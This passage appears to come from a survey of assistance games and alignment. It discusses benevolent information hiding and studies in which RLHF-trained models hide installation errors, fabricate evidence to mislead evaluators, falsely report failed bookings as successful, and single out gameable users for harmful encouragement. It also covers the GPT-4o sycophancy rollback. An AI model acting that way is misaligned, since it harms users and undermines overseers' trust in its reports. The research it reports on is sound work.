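Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. But the length doesn't affect their calculation, because a Boltzmann-rational person responds only to the values of her options.

Other evidence suggests that people can do worse with more information. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) cites reviews in marketing, accounting and other fields that find extra information improves decisions only up to a point.

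In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) used data from people judging whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% of the time when they always saw a computer model's verdict. The researchers then trained a program to predict, for each email, whether seeing the verdict would make a mistake less likely. When the program chose which verdicts to show, for at most about 30% of emails, accuracy rose to about 81%. In a task with noisy pictures, always showing the computer's suggestions raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, so there was much less to gain from withholding them.

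These results don't confirm the Boltzmann explanation. Unlike the manual in the example, which is always right, the computer sometimes gave wrong verdicts. People may have done worse because they trusted a bad verdict rather than because they had learned how little was at stake.

### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has both a benefit and a drawback. The person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. She sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products from her. She then picks among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the quality she can see.

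In each run, the assistant has to hide a fixed number of products, from zero to four. Its best policy is to hide the products whose second quality is lowest, counting a quality it can't see as 0.5. This steers her away from products it can see are bad, but it may also hide the one she would have liked best.

The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They varied β from 0.01 to 100 with an assistant that saw two of the hidden qualities. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding that many did more harm than good. In a separate test, they varied how much the assistant knew. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and the incentive to hide products grew as it saw more of the second qualities.

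The rules of the game determine the exact averages for the extreme cases. A perfectly reliable person here always picks the product with the highest first quality among those she sees.

| Person | Second qualities the assistant sees | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| perfectly reliable | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
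| perfectly reliable | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| perfectly reliable | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

Even in the bottom row, hiding products adds less than 0.1 to the score. If the assistant could instead tell her all five second qualities, and she always picked the product with the highest sum, their score would average about 1.48. So in this game, hiding products is a poor substitute for telling her about them. The experiment has no human subjects, and the simulated person never wonders why a product is missing.

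### If she doesn't know the policy

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that about 70% of the things she thinks are 70% likely turn out to be true. She can treat the assistant as part of her environment and use Bayes' rule to allow for whatever it might be hiding. Interference makes her less certain, but it doesn't make her beliefs wrong on average. If she doesn't know the policy, a calibrated prior over the policies the assistant might be following is enough. She can also allow for policy changes between games if she knows how the assistant started and how it updates.

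In the cluster example, suppose half the pairs of computers are really two CPU machines, and the assistant always makes these look like one of each. Someone who knows this will correctly believe that any such description has a 50% chance of being false.

Most users don't know the policy of the software they use, so the person with the list of CUDA versions may wrongly conclude that the missing ones aren't available. This does no harm within the game, because she only needs to install one version that works. But if she later sets up a machine with different software, she may rule out the version she needs.

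*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) shows how much can depend on this. It studies programs that choose which facts to show a person. The program shares her goal, as the assistant does here. In one example, there are two unknown numbers. The first is 0 or 1, and the second is 0 or a large odd number, say 9. The program is allowed to show her only one. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second otherwise.

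Someone who knows this rule can always work out the missing number. For example, if she sees that the first number is 1, she knows the second is 0, because 1 + 9 is even. Someone who doesn't know the rule has to guess 4.5 for the second number. Her squared error averages 10.25 over all cases, compared with 0.25 if the program had always shown her the second number. The difference grows without limit as the numbers get larger.

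Guo and Spiess recommend designing for a person who takes the facts at face value. Such a design is also much easier to compute when the program may show only a few facts. They simulated this person with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The simulated person formed more accurate beliefs from up to ten facts chosen for each home than from all 43 facts other than the price. Choosing the facts for each home also cut errors by more than half compared with always showing the same ten.

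A person can also miss information that the assistant is trying to give her. In the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, the person could tell from a request for permission which code the assistant had, but only because she knew when it would ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes what happens if she doesn't know when the assistant will ask.

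In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Taking it is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken, and only the robot's sensors can detect the damage. The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is broken. She expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from going ahead, so she would approve if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, although it knows the shelf is broken.

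If she understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken, she would stop it as soon as it asked, and they would lose 100 instead of 840. She might learn this over repeated rounds from the robot's requests, or she might learn from falling stock that its plans can be dangerous. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't cover this case, because in their game only the person has private information.

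Telling people about the policy may itself reduce their trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) reports an experiment on external displays, which automated vehicles use to signal to other road users. Participants who knew that a display might deceive them for their own good trusted it less, whether or not it deceived them.

### Whether this is manipulation

The cluster example is an exception to Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive. The assistant gains nothing from the person's approval, yet its best response to a naive person is to mislead her about the computer. Because it shares her goal, it has no reason to deceive her at her expense, but it may still deceive her for her benefit.

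Emmons and colleagues conclude that "not all observation interference is inherently bad". *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes a stricter view, treating honesty as a limit on what an assistant may do rather than one goal to weigh against others. On this view, deceiving someone for her own good is wrong however much she gains. It would forbid the false description of the computers even though that description raises the total from 6 to 10.5.

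The two views are easier to reconcile for the list of versions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. The constitution also rules out misleading people through selective emphasis. A shortened list with no explanation could fail this test. If the assistant adds the line "incompatible versions hidden" and a button that shows them, the user has no false belief and still always installs a version that works.

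The definition of interference can't settle which cases are acceptable. It doesn't account for what the person already knows, so hiding the version number of her operating system counts as interference even if she saw it a minute ago. But replacing useful news with that same version number doesn't count as interference if the assistant can't show her both, even though it leaves her worse informed. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge these flaws and consider them minor because they don't affect the theorems. The flaws would matter more to a developer who wanted to use the definition to detect manipulation.

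Hiding information can also protect the person from someone else. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that advises a defender while an attacker hears the same advice. In some of these games, the AI can help the defender by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that software used in practice tell users when interference happens and let them override it. This does no harm with the list of versions. With the manual, it may undo the benefit, because the summary helps only as long as she doesn't find out how little is at stake. But the assistant could be wrong about her. If it thinks her β is 1 when her β is really 0.5, the summary leaves her about 0.19 worse off, nearly three times what she would have gained if the assistant had been right.

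People don't always know when more information would help them. Giacchetta and colleagues tested this with 545 participants. Some decided when to see a program's suggestions, up to a limit, and for others the program decided. With pictures, participants were right 80% of the time when the program decided and 77% when they decided themselves. With emails, there was no significant difference, possibly because people followed the advice 96% of the time if they had asked for it but only 85% of the time if it appeared unasked.

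## Chatbots trained on user feedback: manipulation observed in language models

The assistant that shortened the list of CUDA versions did so to get the person a working version. By contrast, training on people's ratings changes a chatbot in whatever way raises those ratings, whether or not the people are better off. In an assistance game, the person's approval is only evidence about θ.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking site returns an error that she can't see. If the chatbot reports the error, she is annoyed but books elsewhere. If it claims that the booking went through, she is pleased until she finds out at the airport that she has no reservation.

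| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| reports the error | 0.3 | 2 |
| claims success | 0.9 | −10 |

Training on ratings favours the false claim, which triples the chance of a thumbs-up but leaves her 12 points worse off. An assistant rewarded according to θ could also learn from the thumbs-up that she wants to be on that flight, which is a reason to tell her that she has no seat.

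It would help if she checked before rating. If she finds out in time that the claim is false with probability d, and then always gives a thumbs-down, the claim earns 0.9(1 − d). This is still more than 0.3 unless d is at least two-thirds.

### Judging by the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what happened. Standard RLHF assumes that they see everything. If they don't, training maximises the reward they would infer from what they see, which we can call approval. (The result assumes that the same events always look the same to them.) They may overestimate or underestimate what really happened, so on average

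approval = true reward + overestimation − underestimation.

If the policy with the most approval is not the one with the most true reward, it has more approval and less true reward than the truly best policy, so it must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy gains approval and increases overestimation, and overjustification when a policy gives up true reward and reduces underestimation. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

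Both can happen when a system installs CUDA. It has already installed the graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can now stop, or try to install CUDA with error messages either logged or suppressed. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the system suppresses the errors. The log shows a successful installation whether or not errors are suppressed. After a failure with errors suppressed, it shows only the drivers, as it would if the system had stopped there.

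If the installation succeeds half the time, a person who sees a log with only the drivers thinks there is a 50% chance that the system hid a failure. She therefore values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What the system does | True reward | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

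RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. The human evaluator already suspects that the policy might be hiding errors, but she still rates a suspicious log above a visible failure. Hiding errors stops improving the policy's ratings only if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and she is 90% sure that a log with only the drivers hides a failure. Stopping is the best choice and is worth 1, but she would value the resulting log at −4.4. She would value an open attempt at its true worth, −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, which will probably fail, because its log shows her that nothing is hidden.

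Too much trust also does harm. In a related example, a successful installation normally adds nothing to the log. If the person is 90% sure that no output means success, the system gets the most approval by not installing the package. If she is only 10% sure, it produces a long log that she doesn't want to read.

### Answers that looked right

*When Your AIs Deceive You* uses simulated people, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to check the models' output before and after RLHF.

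In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

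The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements but had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

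| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless.

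The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the made-up evidence was more convincing afterward. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had fabricated to support it. The model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often after RLHF. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. Evaluators relied on their own tests instead, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

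The programming result partly reflects the set-up, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests. But evaluators wrote tests that the model had never seen, so it had learned more than how to pass two particular tests. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss because developers commonly use such votes to train and compare chatbots.

Nobody had trained these models to mislead people, which made the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

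### Finding the users who can be gamed

A chatbot usually has little personal information about an evaluator hired by a company, but a user may tell it about her job, worries and bad habits before she rates it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot learns to do with such information.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and collected new conversations. In four settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

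| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| The user tells a therapy chatbot that he wants to drink, steal or gamble | encourage him, sometimes with practical advice |
| The user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error he can't see | claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk him out of booking |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | leave out the drawbacks, so that he is more likely to try it |
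| The user asks a political question | agree strongly with his view, however extreme |

In this first experiment, all the users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their bad habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

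This is like the game with rocks and diamonds, in which the agent preferred to ask a fool who approved of everything. A chatbot can't choose its users, but it can learn to recognise the fool. Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while anyone else rates them 2 and 8. If g is the probability that the user is gameable, encouragement earns more when

9g + 2(1 − g) > 5g + 8(1 − g),

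which means g > 0.6. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs a clue that is about 74 times as common among them as among other users. A profile that calls someone gullible could easily be such a clue. If half of all users are gameable, a clue that is 1.5 times as common is enough.

The clue that identifies gameable users can be unrelated to their character. In another version, half of the users were gameable, and profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red and to advise those who liked blue. In a further test, the researchers gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

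When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In some cases it openly planned to deceive him for his benefit. The software cases showed that an assistant with the right goal may sometimes deceive the user for his benefit too, so stated concern for the user isn't enough to tell whether an assistant has the right goal. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produces its reply.

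These results apply to real users only as far as the simulation is realistic, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of it are not. For example, the booking tool failed every time, and users who tried something harmful had a good experience. But the experiment with 2% of users makes the main finding less dependent on such details. The finding requires only that a few people reward harmful replies and that something in their messages distinguishes them from other users.

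### Filters and safety data

Williams and colleagues expected they could prevent most of this fairly easily. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. In the therapy setting, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful even when this data made up three-quarters of the total, though it scored better on standard safety tests.

Published tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language missed most of the problem. The most harmful chatbots often did no worse on them than the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores didn't change at all. A general test is unlikely to include the particular clues that trigger the behaviour.

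The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the chatbot harmful.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter still let many of these conversations through, although its input included the error message and its instructions included a warning that the user couldn't see it. Users might well have discovered the false claim eventually, but those who give up on the trip never discover the error, so the new tactic may be harder to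 detect.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

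Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The ratings helped both to cause the problem and to hide it, because OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of signal it had used in training.

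The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it saw, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later added sycophancy to its release checks and said it would block a release over such behaviour even if users' ratings were good.

This is the best-documented case in a product people were using, but it is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. It also didn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users, as Williams's chatbot did.

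OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change would help in the flight booking example, where the person is satisfied only until she reaches the airport. But it would not help Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, because he stays satisfied.

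### Sycophancy in 2026

The 2024 percentages are for small models that are now long out of date. Newer studies have examined more closely when and how much people reward agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They examined three public collections of human preferences, using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

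| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers choosing the more helpful reply) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People's overall preference for agreement is therefore weak, and much of it is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred replies that did not endorse them. A company that trains on users' votes may get a more sycophantic model than one that pays a varied group of annotators, though people also asked about different things in the two datasets.

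Companies use language models as well as human raters to grade replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when the grading instructions emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. A small model trained this way agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose grader played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

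They found a larger effect without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Past conversations with a different user also raised it, while long passages of unrelated analysis slightly lowered it. Williams's chatbot used the same kind of information to pick out gameable users. But these models had not been trained on the made-up profiles, so the effect doesn't show that they had learned to target anyone.

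People may also dislike a model that doesn't give in to them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with it. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. An "objective" version, told to put accuracy before agreement, answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

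A company that chose between these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one. But participants may have objected to its manner, since they didn't rate it on the questions where it was more accurate. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the version without special instructions, so in these tasks a developer would not have raised the model's ratings by making it even more agreeable.

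Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, which illustrates why researchers have to measure a model's behaviour and its effects separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that measure both, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers count how often a model uses manipulative techniques and test whether participants' beliefs or behaviour change more than those of a control group who only read information cards.

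Developers now report on sycophancy when they release a model. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that its replies are slightly more often too discouraging or moralising. Anthropic also says that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but it makes good test results somewhat less reassuring.

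A model may be able to manipulate people without doing so to please its users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns. A version trained only to be helpful scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautions that the test uses simulated targets and seems to have become too easy. The result shows what the model can do when asked. A model with such abilities would have more ways to raise its ratings if training rewarded manipulation.

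### Putting θ back in

Wen and colleagues ran one comparison relevant to whether these chatbots would have behaved better if training had treated θ as hidden and ratings as evidence about it. When they rewarded the models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. They could train on the true reward only because their questions had an answer key, which most requests lack.

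Lang and colleagues, who describe RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, tried this kind of inference on their installation examples. They gave the learning algorithm exact information about what the person could see and what she would therefore believe. It then found the best policy in three of the four cases where standard RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

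The remaining failure was in the case with an even chance of success, where the system again hid error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so her feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed, and undervalues the other kind to compensate, fits all her feedback. As in the cake-or-death example, only a prior could rule it out.

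Even this partial success required a perfect description of the person's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the description do little harm when her feedback is otherwise enough to identify her goals. But nobody has such a description of a real user, who doesn't form beliefs about every file on her computer.

These experiments confirm that feedback becomes less reliable once a model is trained to maximize it. None of them trained a language model to infer a hidden θ from conversation, so whether that would work remains open. Researchers could test it more fairly with the simulated users of Williams and colleagues, by giving each user a fixed θ, such as wanting to quit smoking, and scoring the chatbot by θ instead of by the user's rating. The chatbot would see only the conversation, and encouraging that user to keep smoking would not raise its score.

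Training a network this way, as the Minecraft assistant was trained, shifts the difficulty to designing the simulation. If the designers mistake a smoker's craving for his θ, the chatbot will learn the same bad advice it learned from ratings. The designers also need a way to judge whether a reply served the user's θ. If they leave this to another language model, the chatbot can learn to exploit whatever that model misses, just as it learned to talk users out of their trips when the filter caught its false claims.

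## Building houses in Minecraft: solving a large assistance game

A chatbot company can't train on θ because it doesn't know what its users want. In a simulation, the designers choose θ, so they can reward an assistant for serving the true goal while hiding that goal from it. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Their assistant helps a person build a house without knowing what the house should look like.

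### Why the games stayed small

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, partly because exact planning is intractable in general, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note.

A good human model is also harder to find for a large game. The Boltzmann rule may describe someone making soup well enough, since she has only a few sensible moves, but someone building a house takes hundreds of actions in an order that depends on her habits and skill. If the assistant has the wrong model of how she builds, it will also misjudge which house she wants.

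### The building game

The Minecraft game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. On each turn, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players see the whole grid and each other's actions, but only the person sees the finished house, θ, which appears on her screen as a transparent blueprint. Each of several hundred positions has ten possibilities, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The researchers took their goals from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and held some out for testing.

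The shared reward at each step is

(blocks left to place or break before the step) − (blocks left to place or break after it).

A correct action therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player takes it. Some kinds of help require little knowledge of θ. Every house needs a foundation, so the assistant can start digging early, just as the kitchen assistant could make the crust before it knew the filling. The assistant needs to know more before it can add decorations.

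### An assistant that learned to do nothing

Once the designers have fixed the person's behaviour, the assistant faces the POMDP described in the kitchen case. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard trial-and-error algorithm for training neural networks. PPO easily learned to build the target house when it could see it, but learned to build almost nothing when the target was hidden.

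The reward explains much of this. If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained network is nearly always wrong, so it first learns to stop building, and then gets no practice working out what to build. The person's successes and mistakes also change the shared reward, which makes it harder for the assistant to tell what its own actions achieved.

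The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. In a footnote, they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may prevent the person from acting so that it can act instead. Suppose 100 blocks are left, the assistant knows where they all go, and the person would place half of them. Under the shared reward, the assistant gets 100 whoever places the blocks. If only its own blocks count, it gets 50 by working alongside her and 100 by keeping her away from the house.

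### Predicting the house and planning ahead

The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows the result of each move from the rules. In the building game, the result also depends on what the person does, and the score depends on a house the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to produce four outputs from the history of the game so far:

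- a policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

The network can handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals because it predicts each position separately instead of listing whole houses. It gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. If it assigns a 70% chance that a position should hold a plank, placing a plank there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. These probabilities leave out how the positions depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be all brick or all stone, the network can only give each material 50% at every wall position. But once the person places a brick, it can predict brick for the rest of the walls.

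During training, the assistant chooses its moves by tree search. It simulates many possible continuations of the game, and at each simulated step it takes the action with the highest

estimated value + c × policy probability × √(number of simulations that reached this point) / (1 + number that tried this action).

The first term favours actions that did well in earlier simulations. The second favours actions to which the policy gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. The search then samples the person's action from the network's prediction, computes the new state of the grid, and uses the goal prediction to estimate the reward. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the value output to estimate the reward from the rest of the game and updates its estimates for the earlier steps. After the search, the assistant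 favours the action that was tried most often.

The person's simulated action becomes part of the history, so the next goal prediction takes it into account. The search can therefore value a move partly for what her response would reveal about her goal.

After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy towards the actions the search chose, the value estimate towards the rewards that followed, the goal prediction towards the real house, and the action prediction towards what the person actually did. Another loss term stops the goal prediction from shifting too far towards the most recent houses. In a separate test, removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%. A version whose network had no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing.

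The table shows averages over 1,000 games on new houses with the same simulated person, who imitates recorded players. Each of her actions places or breaks a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Her actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| the same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
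| the same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero cut her work by about a fifth, and the pair also finished more of the house.

### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant that works well with one simulated person may not work well with real people. To find a better human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped. They then compared eight human models with these recordings. The table shows four of the models. The prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people building alone.

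| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained by PPO to earn reward | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| trained by AlphaZero to earn reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The PPO model is roughly Boltzmann-rational, like the people in most of the earlier cases, and it predicted real people's actions worst. One likely reason is that a house can be built in many equally good orders, and training only for reward does not favor the ones people use. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up, and it fell far behind real builders. piKL, the model in the fourth row, searches for actions that earn reward but starts from the imitation model's probabilities. It worked at nearly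 the same speed as real people.

Assistants trained with piKL models generally helped the most across all the simulated people, and those trained with the two reward-driven models helped the least. The researchers chose the piKL model for the final assistant. Unlike the teachers in the paperclips case, this simulated person doesn't work out what the assistant will infer from her actions, so training finds a best response to her rather than an optimal policy pair.

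### Sixteen players

In the final test, 16 participants each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

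Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and broke the others.

The comparison with imitation is less informative than the ratings make it look. The imitation assistant first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions from 10,000 games, but it then had only about nine recordings of the expert helping someone, while AssistanceZero could practise helping in simulation for as long as the researchers wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out RLHF, because it is hard to rate a single move such as a step to the left. The study is good evidence that solving a large assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but it doesn't show whether a serious attempt at RLHF would have done worse.

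### Does this remove the incentive to deceive?

The Minecraft experiment doesn't test Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive. Both players see the whole grid, the assistant can't send messages, and nobody's approval affects its training, so the assistant has almost no way to deceive anyone and nothing to gain by it. In the software-installation case, the assistant had the right reward but still had a reason to mislead someone who knew less than it did. A test of the claim would have to hide part of the building from the person.

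The argument also depends on a reward available only in simulation, because training compares each game with the real blueprint, and no such blueprint exists for a user's wishes. The designers must choose what θ contains, and here it contains only blocks. A player who wanted to build the roof herself would be annoyed to find it finished, but the assistant earns the same reward whoever builds it. The simulated person never gets annoyed, so training gives the assistant no reason to leave the roof to the player.

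An advantage of training in simulation is that the assistant doesn't learn from real players' ratings, so it can't learn to manipulate players as the chatbots did. If a company later fine-tuned it on ratings, the incentive to manipulate players would return.

### What learners can guarantee

Nobody has proved how close AssistanceZero comes to the best possible assistant. The guarantee for repeated play from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues covers a simpler game, with one action and one response per round. They state it in terms of assistance regret:

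α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players actually earned).

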